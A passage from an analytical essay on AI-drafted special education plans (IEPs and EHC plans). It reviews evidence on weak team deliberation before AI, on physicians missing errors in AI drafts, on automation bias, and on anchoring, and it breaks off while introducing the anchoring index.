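*From Personalized to Programmed*, an October 2025 CDT report by Ariana Aboulafia, makes a legal version of the case. It notes that some AI tools use very little information about a student to produce a whole IEP that a teacher can copy and paste. It says that using such a plan, especially without significant editing, "likely would not satisfy the individualized requirements of IDEA" (quoted in GovTech). Aboulafia also warns that the tools' biases could end up in the plan, partly because their training data often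 underrepresents students with disabilities.

This claim is narrower than the argument about deliberation. It concerns plans that are drafted from little information and then lightly edited, so it mostly doesn't apply to a teacher who works as carefully as Casey Celeste. It also concerns whether the plan fits the child, and a team can approve a well-fitting plan without deliberating.

CDT grants that AI may sometimes help with individualization. Its report suggests that if developers train a tool properly and test it for bias, the tool might recommend accommodations suited to a child's profile and make the language of plans clearer to parents and more focused on the child's strengths. Fleming-Kendall, the former school administrator in Ohio, goes further, arguing that responsible use of AI strengthens compliance with the IDEA and helps parents understand data and advocate for their children.

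CDT's "likely" is a lawyer's prediction, because courts had apparently not ruled on an AI-drafted IEP by mid-2026. In a June 2026 legal alert in NASET's magazine, the special education law scholar Perry Zirkel described a Utah decision from that May as the first appearance of AI in special education litigation. The parents' lawyer in that case had cited cases invented by AI, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay the school district $7,000.

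### Older software and better models

Zirkel is skeptical that AI drafts are a new kind of problem. He told Disability Scoop that other IEP software also saves time and may also fail to meet a student's individual needs because of "the constraints of the technology for customization and accuracy". The Georgetown group's own findings partly support him. People who write IEPs by hand also overuse the 80% mark, according to Smith and colleagues, who attribute this to training, regulatory pressure and the wish for goals that a school can defend.

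A teacher who picks a goal from a drop-down list sees the other options, and the wording is usually general enough that she knows it could apply to anyone. A chatbot, by contrast, typically gives her one version, written around the details she has just entered, and she has to think to ask for alternatives. The comparison with older software therefore weakens the claim that AI drafts are uniquely harmful, but it does not show that they are harmless.

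Supporters can also reply that the audit tested the tools under the worst conditions. The program has fewer gaps to fill when the notes are as full as Celeste's or when a chatbot asks follow-up questions. Current language models may also prompt the user for a missing grade level, whereas the spring 2025 models made one up. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit with 2026 versions of the tools and published the results, so we don't know how many of the faults remain.

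Better drafts would address the audit's findings more fully than the critics' objections. Richer notes and a stronger model should reduce invented facts and stereotypes. These improvements would not give Jackson's team a reason to consider goals that are missing from the draft, and a draft that is usually right may get less scrutiny. But weak scrutiny harms the child less when the draft is good. Someone who cares mainly about the finished plan may accept that trade-off, but it is harder to accept for someone who thinks the law gives parents a real share in the decision.

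### What the argument predicts

If the critics are right, people who review a flawed draft should make mistakes that people who work from the child's file would avoid. They should also overlook needs the draft omits more often than false statements it contains.

If the critics are right, even a draft without errors will influence the plan, and a better language model will reduce errors without removing that influence. Researchers could test for it by giving some teams a draft in which a student like Jackson works on reading aloud, and others an equally sound draft in which he works on understanding longer texts. The critics would expect the final plans to differ in the same way, even after a full discussion. If both groups arrived at similar plans, the draft would have had little influence.

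The argument also implies that teams with an AI draft will discuss fewer alternatives, and that parents' comments will change fewer goals. To test this, researchers would have to compare these teams with teams that start from a teacher's draft and with teams that start without a draft. Counting edits would not be enough, since a good draft needs few. If a teacher's draft narrows the discussion as much as an AI draft does, Zirkel's comparison holds, and schools would do better to change the point at which teams see a draft than to ban the chatbot.

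## The case that deliberation was weak before AI

Critics of AI drafting compare it with a team that works out a child's plan together, but Perry Zirkel's comparison with older software suggests judging it by what teams actually did before chatbots. Researchers have observed planning meetings since the late 1970s and have often seen a teacher go through a plan she had already written while the parents listened and signed. If most meetings were like that, an AI draft may take away very little deliberation.

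### What observers saw at IEP meetings

In the first years after Congress required IEPs, researchers observed 14 meetings in three North Carolina school districts. Every two minutes an observer noted who was speaking, to whom and about what. The special education teacher spoke about twice as often as the parent. Three of the 14 parents made 63% of the parents' contributions, and in the four shortest meetings, which lasted six to 20 minutes, observers noted no parent speaking more than twice. Parents and educators set goals together at only one meeting. Before that meeting, the father, a psychologist, had told the teacher that his wife was coming to help write the goals.

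The researchers planned to observe 21 meetings, but the schools cancelled seven when the parents didn't attend. In all seven cases, the teacher had already written the IEP, and the staff either rescheduled the meeting or sent the plan home for a signature. These cases are better evidence that meetings ratified finished plans than the count of who spoke, because staff who still had something to decide would have had a reason to meet.

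Martin and colleagues (2006) observed 109 meetings in middle and high schools and recorded who was talking in 17,804 ten-second intervals. Special education teachers talked in 51% of those intervals, family members in 15% and the students themselves in 3%. If the observers covered each meeting from start to finish, the average meeting lasted about 27 minutes, and the family spoke for about four minutes.

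Newer studies are smaller but had similar findings. In 2011, Ruppar and Gaffney analyzed one meeting about a five-year-old boy. His parents spoke in about 14% of the intervals, according to *A Description of Parent Input in IEP Development* (Kurth, McQueston and colleagues, 2019). For *Decision-Making in Special Education* (2015), Richman observed four meetings about students with emotional or behavioral disabilities and concluded that special educators held a disproportionate share of the power to decide. *‘It should be teamwork’*, by Bacon and Causton-Theoharis, draws on observations of meetings and interviews with parents, and describes bureaucratic routines that kept parents from taking part as equals.

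Speaking time is only a rough measure of influence, because a teacher needs a while to report test results and a parent can change a plan with one sentence. Kurth and colleagues therefore looked for the parents' influence in the plans themselves. They collected 88 IEPs of students who needed extensive support, most of whom had autism or an intellectual disability, and checked whether each concern the parents had raised led to a goal or a service. Of the 124 concerns, 41 led to neither. One mother wanted her teenage daughter to learn to set her own goals, but one of the goals in the plan was for the girl to comply with adults' directions. In 24 of the plans, the only evidence of the parents' involvement was a checkbox confirming that they had taken part.

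Teams may have discussed some of those 41 concerns and found good reasons to leave them out. Kurth and colleagues did not have notes from the meetings, so they could not tell. But their test for whether a goal matched a concern was also lenient. If a parent wanted the child to "improve learning", any goal about learning counted as a match. Some matches may also have had nothing to do with the parent's request, since a child who barely speaks will usually have a communication goal whether or not a parent asks for one.

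The professionals did not always use their share of the time to weigh evidence. Ysseldyke, Algozzine and colleagues (1982), in *Declaring students eligible for learning disability services*, analyzed videotapes of 20 meetings at which school teams decided whether a child qualified for special education. The researchers judged 83% of the statements irrelevant and saw little sign that the teams applied formal criteria. Teams were more likely to find a child eligible when staff presented more information, but the kind of information had little to do with the criteria in use at the time. These teams were deciding whether a child should have a plan, and a remark irrelevant to that decision may still be useful for writing the plan.

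Disability Scoop's *Most Parents Pleased With Role In Child's IEP* (2012) describes a study of the families of more than 10,000 students aged 11 to 19. About 70% of the parents who had attended their child's latest meeting called their involvement in decisions "about right", and most of the others wanted more. Smaller studies have had less positive results. *Six Things to Never Say or Hear During an IEP Meeting*, by Cheatham, Hart and colleagues, cites a review of ten studies of parents' views, only one of which found that most parents had a good experience overall.

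But parents can be satisfied with a meeting that decided nothing. The North Carolina parents rated the decision about their child's placement five out of five on average, although placement came up less than once per meeting on average. One mother walked about two miles in freezing weather to a six-minute meeting and was pleased with it. The researchers thought that some parents may not have known what the meeting was for, or were relieved to hear that their child would get extra help.

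### Why groups miss what one member knows

A team can fail to use what parents know even when everyone present wants to hear it. Psychologists study this problem with hidden profiles, decisions where a group can identify the best option only by combining facts that its members hold separately.

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) reports an early experiment of this kind. Groups of four students chose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the most good points. In some groups every member read the full profiles. In the others each member read only part of them, and the experimenters divided the facts so that A looked worse to each person than it was. In one version they also made candidate B look better.

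| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 8 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |
| What each member read when the facts were divided | 2 good points, 4 bad | 4 good points, 1 bad |

Each of the four members had a different two of A's eight good points, so the group had all eight if its members mentioned them. Of the 18 groups in which everyone had read all the facts, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups in which the facts were divided. This happened even though Stasser and Titus had warned members of the divided groups that others might have information they lacked. After the discussion, these members remembered more of the winner's good points than before, but not significantly more of its bad ones.

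Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. In a group of four, a fact that one person knows then comes up 30% of the time, while a fact that all four know comes up about 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already prefer. Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so in some groups they split the members' early support between B and C, but those groups did no better at finding A.

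A parent is often like the student with the missing fact. Suppose only the Millers know that Jackson gets through whole chapters at home if he can follow the text while listening to a recording. Everyone from the school has seen his decoding scores, so anyone might bring them up, but the recordings will come up only if the Millers mention them. A draft widens this gap, whoever writes it, because everyone who reads it becomes familiar with its contents, which don't include what only the Millers know.

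In one of the plans that Kurth and colleagues collected, a mother had noticed that her son head-butted when he was thirsty or needed a diaper change. A team that didn't know this might well have treated the behavior as aggression and written a goal to reduce it.

Unlike the students in the experiment, parents care a great deal about the outcome and usually realize that they know things the school does not, and the team has to consider their concerns. But parents have lower standing in the meeting. Experiments suggest that group members whom others see as less capable gain respect by repeating what everyone already knows, and may risk offering something new only later. Similarly, the North Carolina observers saw staff explain test results near the beginning, often vaguely, without parents asking them to clarify. Parents became more active toward the end, when they seemed more relaxed, but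 a six-minute meeting may be over before that happens.

Longer meetings might not solve the problem. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups, as The Psychologist, a British magazine, reported. Groups that shared what only one or a few members knew tended to make better decisions, but groups that talked more tended to share less of this information. Even if AI saves time, then, deliberation might not improve, because a team could spend the extra time going over the draft. However, a separate meta-analysis of 20 publications found that groups' tendency to favor facts everyone already knows was smaller than expected, especially when they had few options to choose from.

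AI can also help groups with this problem. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three worked on a hidden-profile hiring task. Without help, 32.6% of the groups agreed on the right candidate, compared with 56.5% when a language model guided the discussion. In earlier experiments, such facilitators could get people to share more information but did not reliably improve their decisions. The model in this experiment helped people discuss what they knew, whereas a drafting tool proposes a plan before the discussion starts. Weak discussions are therefore a good reason to try AI as a facilitator, but a much weaker reason to let it write the plan.

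### Goal banks and copied plans

Schools had prewritten IEP goals long before they had language models. Teachers could choose them from goal banks, which are collections of such goals in books or IEP software. Cheatham and colleagues describe an imaginary meeting at which a mother talks about her son's long struggle with math. The teacher then says that the school has a new book of goals and adds, "We picked a few and entered them on the IEP." The teacher then has only to read the goals aloud and get the mother's signature.

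Cheatham and colleagues made this scene up as a warning, so it cannot show how common the practice was. They think a goal bank, which many districts provide, can be a productive place to start if the team adapts the goals to the child. They also suggest that schools might give parents the draft goals a few weeks before the meeting. The teacher's mistake was to call the plan "all done", because federal commentary quoted by Wrightslaw, a website on special education law, allows a draft before the meeting but not a final IEP.

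Smith and Brownell (1995) recount that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s researchers recommended more training for teachers and more informative forms, but that IEPs did not improve as hoped. Teachers were filling in plans without much individual thought well before software made this easy, so the drafting tool cannot be the only cause.

In England the evidence comes mostly from the plans themselves. Dickens, in *Wrong names and rule-breaking*, an investigation for the education newspaper Schools Week, found one phrase 40 times in ten EHC plans from Milton Keynes. The phrase was a request for the school's special needs coordinator to share the child's strategies with all staff every half term. A plan from Sunderland repeated the same paragraphs of support for all four of the child's outcomes. Phil Humphreys, a director at the school group Lift Schools, said that in the most extreme cases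 councils had copied other children's plans and left the wrong name in.

Families had some chance to correct such mistakes, because they see a draft before the council issues the final plan. But inspectors in Hertfordshire found that final plans still contained errors parents had pointed out in the drafts. This is a more serious failure of deliberation than the copying, because parents had read the drafts carefully and the council did not act on what they found.

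Vague wording was more common than wrong names. Under the official code of practice, a plan should normally quantify a child's support, for example in hours. Consultants from Premier Advisory Group reviewed nearly 400 plans from 20 schools and school trusts, and judged that more than 90% did not comply with the code. In one group of about 140 plans, only five quantified more than half of the support they listed. The sample was not random, and schools short of money for pupils' support have a reason to want such a review.

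A vague plan may also be the result of careful thought. Councils have a legal duty to provide the support that a plan specifies, and Matt Keer, a writer on special needs, told Dickens that empty wording suits them. A caseworker who writes that a girl needs "1:1 or small group support" may have considered the council's budget carefully while giving little thought to the girl. Andre Imich, a former government adviser, gave a more sympathetic reason: too much detail may restrict people and is not always best for the child. The repeated paragraphs in the Sunderland plan are harder to explain by either reason.

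Critics of EHC plans often point out that the tribunal upholds about 96% of the family appeals it hears. This suggests that councils defend many decisions they cannot justify, but it is weak evidence about the typical plan. Most families never appeal, and those who reach a hearing usually have a serious complaint and the time or money to pursue it. Many other cases end earlier because the council gives way or the family withdraws. Some appeals are against a council's refusal to assess a child, so there is no plan to judge.

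### What an AI draft replaces

Most of the American evidence of poor deliberation before AI concerns meetings, but teachers had usually done their thinking before the meeting began. In North Carolina, the teacher had already written the plan, which meant choosing what the child would work on. If the meeting was a formality, that choice was most of the deliberation the child got. A district that judges by the meetings alone might therefore underestimate what it could lose by having AI draft the plan.

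Weak meetings could therefore make AI drafts more harmful. A team can correct a draft that nobody thought about by arguing the plan through, but not by only listening and signing. If a chatbot chooses the goals, the teacher checks the wording and the team approves the result, no one may have asked whether Jackson should be working on decoding at all.

The teacher also does some of her thinking with other people. Hartmann (2016) followed two elementary school IEP teams for a year and found that a few members controlled the work, much of which they did in short exchanges during the school day. An observer who came only to the annual meeting would have missed these exchanges. To describe how Jackson copes in class, his special education teacher may stop his classroom teacher in the corridor and ask. She has less reason to ask if the chatbot has already written a plausible paragraph about it.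 Such exchanges cannot replace the discussion that the law requires, because the parents are not there, but they may have made some plans better than the meetings suggest.

An AI draft does much less harm when the writer would not have thought about the plan anyway. For the boy whose plan contained another child's name, a chatbot given even brief notes would probably have done better than copying and pasting did. AI may also do little harm in many EHC plans, because the psychologist and therapists have already done much of the thinking in their reports, though somebody still has to notice where the reports disagree.

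The effect of AI depends on how the writer worked before, and the observers at IEP meetings did not watch anyone write. A district could learn something about its own practice by comparing each child's plan with last year's and with other children's. If whole paragraphs match, AI is mainly replacing copying. If the goals change from year to year in ways that follow the child's progress, a teacher has probably been thinking about them, and the district has more to lose from using AI.

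Teams owe it to children to consider their parents' concerns, even if most teams deliberated poorly before AI. A district can reasonably ask whether AI drafts are better than its current practice. But if its teams have neglected this duty for years, a tool that does no further harm still leaves them in breach of it.

The averages also don't show that some teams did deliberate. In North Carolina, three parents did most of the parents' talking, and their meetings were the three longest. One family helped write the goals. A district that introduces AI drafts usually does so for all its teams, including those where parents and teachers were already working out the plan together.

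## Do reviewers catch errors in a draft?

A team that starts from an AI draft depends on somebody noticing its errors. Ohio's guidance for schools, Somerset Council's procedure and Mary Acebu's routine all rely on a person to read and correct the draft. Nobody appears to have tested how well this works by planting errors in AI-drafted plans and counting how many a teacher or caseworker finds. Researchers have run such tests on doctors, who also review text about one person, often in a hurry, and take responsibility for it.

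### Drafted replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff with the questions American patients send their doctors through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a simulation, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 such messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines. A third did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal complication of diabetes, to a stomach bug.

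In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 physicians missed each error. Only one corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty replies unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the reply without fixing the error. Edits are therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft for errors. A district that logs teachers' changes to AI drafts might find many improvements in wording but still not know whether anyone had compared the goals with the child's assessments.

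Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. If so, a more accurate tool could make reviewers even less attentive. But no group of physicians in the study wrote replies from scratch, so the results don't show how many of the errors the drafts caused. Some physicians may not have known the current vaccine guidance and would have given the old advice without a draft. That explanation fits the case of the sick child less well, where only five of the 20 physicians flagged the child's condition.

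An earlier study, *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4's own mistakes instead of planted ones. *The Lancet Digital Health* published it in 2024 as *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*. Six oncologists each wrote replies to 26 messages from invented cancer patients, then edited GPT-4's drafts for 26 others. They judged 58% of the 156 drafts acceptable without editing. They thought that 11 could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one could cause a death.

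The oncologists also rewrote drafts more heavily when they considered them harmful. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the oncologists recognized bad drafts and tended to correct them. This is only partly reassuring, because the same oncologists rated the harm and made the edits, so one who overlooked a danger would have rated the draft safe and left it alone.

The edited replies stayed close to the drafts, averaging 160 words, compared with 169 in the drafts and 34 in the replies the oncologists wrote themselves. They contained more education and self-care advice than the oncologists' own replies, but were less likely to promise direct action, such as prescribing a drug or ordering a test. Even if every sentence in such a reply is correct, the patient may not get the test, which would be an omission error.

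The oncologists did not know who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they thought a person had. They edited more when they suspected AI. The suspicion may have made them more careful, or they may have suspected AI because the draft was poor. If suspicion makes reviewers more careful, schools have a practical reason to tell the whole team which parts of a plan came from a chatbot.

Doctors may also be more careful with real patients than in a simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that in live pilots, clinicians used few of the AI drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The pilots did not consistently save time. A reviewer who rewrites most drafts is probably catching more errors, but a school would not buy a drafting tool if its staff had to rewrite most of the drafts.

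Review can work well when the reviewer has something to check the text against. According to *For the record*, a 2026 review of machine-written clinical notes, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just seen the patient can compare the note with what she remembers of the visit. Even then, omissions are harder to find. In simulations, clinicians took an average of four and a half minutes to edit one draft note. Checking a whole IEP to the same standard would take far longer.

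### Wrong advice from any source

In other experiments, doctors receive a suggested diagnosis and make their own decision. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups of 22. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional sources. One group saw the recommendations unchanged, while the researchers put errors into three of the six shown to the other group.

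Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from then scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group with the faulty recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower, after statistical adjustment. It also named the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. The 14 points are an average over all six cases, three of which had no planted error. If the groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three was about 28 points.

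Training did not prevent this, although it can help in other ways. In one randomized trial, structured training in AI raised physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a university talk announcement. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings with 72 AI-trained physicians.

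The comparison group in Qazi's trial had ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, although the announcement calls its members "unassisted physicians". Nobody worked without AI, so the trial cannot show whether physicians did worse with faulty advice than they would have done without AI advice.

In their reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu made the broader objection that it shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A physician who reads the same mistake in a textbook, or hears it from a respected colleague, may also go wrong, and nobody would call that automation bias.

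Researchers could give another control group the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but attribute them to an experienced physician. If this group did as badly as the group whose advice was attributed to ChatGPT, the ChatGPT label would have added nothing to the harm. A group given no recommendations would show how many physicians would have made the mistakes on their own.

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already compared physicians' responses to chest X-ray advice presented as human or AI. They gave 265 physicians eight cases each, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Human experts had written all of it, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Incorrect advice made the diagnoses much worse, and the label made no significant difference. More than a quarter of the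 radiologists, and over 40% of the physicians from internal and emergency medicine, misdiagnosed both cases that came with incorrect advice.

Radiologists rated advice as lower in quality when they believed it came from AI, but they relied on it just as much. A teacher who says she is skeptical of chatbots may therefore be no safer as a reviewer than one who is enthusiastic about them.

This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. It also fits Perry Zirkel's view that AI drafts have much in common with what came before, since a mistake in a colleague's draft may be about as hard to resist as one in ChatGPT's. The objection is less useful to a school choosing a tool, because Jackson gets the wrong goal either way, and a chatbot gives every reviewer a finished proposal for every child. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually ask a colleague for advice after looking at the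 case themselves, and can discuss it, whereas a teacher may see the AI draft first.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish trial from September 2026 in which 13 family physicians conducted 260 voice consultations with simulated patients, all difficult cases. The physicians saw an AI assistant's suggestions during some consultations and worked without them in the others, while the assistant ran out of sight in the background.

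When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestions gave a matching wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who couldn't see them. Much of the apparent overreliance was therefore probably due to hard cases, which led physicians and the assistant to the same mistake. The remaining gap of 17 points could be chance in a trial of this size, though it could also reflect real overreliance. Overall, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant (74.6% of consultations) than without it (62.3%). One of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

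Any count of errors that survive review has the same problem. Jackson's teacher might approve a draft that omits assistive technology, but she might also have left it out of a plan she wrote herself. Only a comparison with plans written unaided can show whether the draft made the omission more likely.

### Good advice and willing listeners

Doctors follow good advice as well as bad. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. They answered four questions about the patient's care, and after each one they consulted GPT-4's advice and could change their answer. Their average score rose from 47% to 65% when the actor was a white man and from 63% to 80% when the actor was a Black woman.

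They had the most room to improve on the first question, what to do with the patient. At the start, only 12% chose the correct answer, a full dose of aspirin and a trip to the emergency department. Most of the others chose a daily baby aspirin and an urgent stress test within two or three days.

The study is weaker evidence that AI helps than the term "randomized trial" suggests. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned which version of the video each physician saw, but every physician got the AI's advice. Some might have corrected themselves on a second look without it. The study also used only one case, on which GPT-4 gave good advice.

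By May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes responded to the same prompts by recommending the stress test instead. If the physicians had seen that advice, it would have confirmed the mistake that 62% of them had made. Their willingness to revise was useful because the advice happened to be right, and the study does not show whether they could have told good advice from bad.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that people can't easily tell whether AI has improved their judgment. In an exercise, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most. Both those who improved and those who got worse rated the chatbot as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the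 same. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. Second-year students know much less than practicing doctors, but the result is still a reason not to rely on teachers' own reports that AI improves their plans.

People can also ignore advice they should take. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access often did not use its better answers, so a reviewer may also remove good material from a draft.

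### Experience and loss of skill

Researchers knew about automation bias before chatbots. Goddard and colleagues (2012) reviewed 74 studies of it, many on computer systems that advise clinicians. They pooled the results of a few and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Task, workload, trust and experience seemed to affect how often people followed the wrong advice.

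Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists rated 20% to 25% correctly, and very experienced ones about 45%.

Experience helped more in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%. Among very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence about experience in general. Together the two studies suggest that experience is a useful but unreliable defense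 against AI errors. Some pathologists in a later experiment lacked this defense and gave up their own correct estimates for an AI's wrong ones.

This complicates the case for helping new teachers with AI. In Rakap's experiment, novices wrote much better goals with ChatGPT. But if teachers resemble radiologists in this respect, novices are also the reviewers most likely to accept a bad suggestion. Schools with many vacancies have more novices.

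Experienced teachers who use AI every week might also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopies in Poland. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using AI to point out suspicious growths. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI to point out growths. But the study wasn't randomized, and other changes at the clinics, or in the patients who had the procedure without AI, could explain some of the drop.

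A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it, not a significant change. The trial's margin of error makes a fall as steep as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths. Inexperienced doctors found more with the AI, but had no significant advantage after the researchers removed it.

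Loss of skill is possible, but this evidence is far from establishing it and may not apply well to teachers. Spotting a polyp is a visual skill that doctors practice several times a day, while a teacher writes perhaps a few dozen plans a year and keeps observing children whether or not she uses a chatbot. She might more plausibly lose the habit of going back to her records before she settles on a goal.

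### How many errors remain

AI-drafted plans can end up with fewer errors than plans teachers write without AI, even when reviewers miss most of the draft's errors. In an invented example, a district's plans contain 1,000 items, such as test scores, goals and numbers of weekly sessions. Teachers who write without AI get 60 items wrong. The AI drafts get 80 wrong, and reviewers miss 60% of those errors, so 48 remain.

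| Invented district, 1,000 items | Errors in the AI draft | Errors that reviewers miss | Errors left in the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers write without AI | none | none | 60 (6%) |
| AI draft wrong on 8% of items | 80 | 60% of 80 | 48 (4.8%) |
| AI draft wrong on 15% of items | 150 | 60% of 150 | 90 (9%) |

With the better draft, 48 errors remain after review. The plans are more accurate than those teachers wrote alone, even though the AI draft started with more errors than the teachers' plans and reviewers missed most of its errors. With the worse draft, 90 errors remain. If reviewers miss 60% of errors, AI drafts make the district's plans more accurate only when less than 10% of the draft's items are wrong, because 60% of 10% is 6%, the teachers' error rate when they worked alone.

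A supporter could therefore correctly report that errors in the district had fallen by a fifth, while a critic could correctly report that reviewers there had failed at most of what the district's policy asks of them. Breast screening is a real example of such a net gain. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez describes, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, even though wrong suggestions can mislead people who read mammograms.

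The calculation leaves out mistakes that reviewers add. The better draft has 920 correct items. If reviewers spoil 2% of them, they add about 18 errors and bring the total to 66, more than the teachers made alone. The calculation also keeps the miss rate the same when the tool improves. If a newer model is wrong on only 4% of items, but reviewers trust it so much that they miss 90% of its errors, 36 errors remain. That is the lowest total so far, although reviewers catch only 4 of the 40 errors.

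A count of errors also gives every error the same weight. In Biro's experiment, a typo and a failure to recognize a child's emergency would each count as one. A chatbot might remove dozens of wrong dates and names from a district's plans but add a few services for needs that children do not have, and the total number of errors would still go down.

No one has measured these rates for IEPs or EHC plans. Biro's physicians missed two-thirds of the errors, close to the 60% in the example, but that figure comes from 20 people and four errors that the researchers had chosen. A district could find its own figures by having staff check a sample of finished plans, some drafted with AI and some without, against the children's files.

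### From medicine to individual plans

The medical results apply best to the parts of a plan that have a right answer. If a psychologist's report recommends three sessions a week and the draft says two, the draft is wrong. A caseworker with the report open can find this error, much as a doctor can correct a note of a visit she remembers. But a caseworker with a backlog might miss it, as many of Biro's physicians probably would.

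Many other items have no single correct answer, because several goals may suit the same child. A study could count how often teachers overlook an invented sensory problem, but not, in the same way, how often they accept the second-best goal. The share of errors that reviewers catch therefore covers only some of what a team has to decide, and arguably the less important part.

Feedback is slower too. A doctor who sends a child with ketoacidosis home may learn of the mistake within a day. If Jackson misses his reading goal, his teacher finds out over months, and even then she can't be sure whether the goal was wrong, the teaching was poor or he had a bad year. She has few chances to learn which parts of the chatbot's drafts to distrust, so the chatbot could repeat the same error for years.

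Teachers know the child, whereas the physicians in these experiments worked with invented patients or images and had little other information to check the machine's suggestion against. Doctors with a real patient in front of them may rely on it less. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics in which a computer analysis could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who did not. The researchers took this as evidence that the physicians had not simply adopted what the chatbot wrote. They did not plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how many the physicians would have caught. But it suggests that people with their own source of information copy less than the simulations imply. This protection would be weakest for a teacher with a new class in September and for a caseworker who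 knows a child mainly from reports.

A plan also has more than one reviewer. If a teacher and a parent each missed 60% of the errors independently, only 36% would get past both, or about 29 of the 80 errors in the invented district's better draft. But real reviewers are unlikely to be independent. The teacher may assume the Millers will point out any errors, while the Millers assume the school has checked. Parents are still the reviewers most likely to notice a false statement about their child's life at home, if they see the draft in time.

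## Does a draft shift judgment when nothing in it is wrong?

A reviewer who catches every error in a draft may still end up with a different plan than she would have written without it. Suppose one draft gives Jackson 60 minutes of reading support a week and another gives him 180. The extra support would give him more practice with long words but less time in lessons with his friends. A sensible team could defend either figure, so someone checking for mistakes would have no reason to change it. How much help he gets might then depend on which draft the team saw.

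A draft with nothing wrong in it can shift judgment only if the facts leave room for choice, and they often leave a lot. Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, reports that experienced judges who read the same file on a shoplifter chose anything from acquittal to 15 months in prison. For a rape case, their decisions ranged from acquittal to five and a half years. The judges considered the files realistic and complete. In research by Uhl and Pickett, described by the University of Cambridge, some judges would have dropped a theft case, while others would have sent the thief to prison for four months for the identical offense. A penal code at least limits the range for judges, but the IDEA does not say how many minutes of help a child with a reading disability should get.

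### Measuring the pull of a draft

The anchoring index, which Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995, shows how far a starting value moves a group of people. Researchers give one group a high value (the high anchor) and a similar group a low one, then compare their final judgments:

anchoring index = (average judgment after the high anchor − average judgment after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

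The index is zero if the anchors made no difference and one if the groups ended up as far apart as the anchors.

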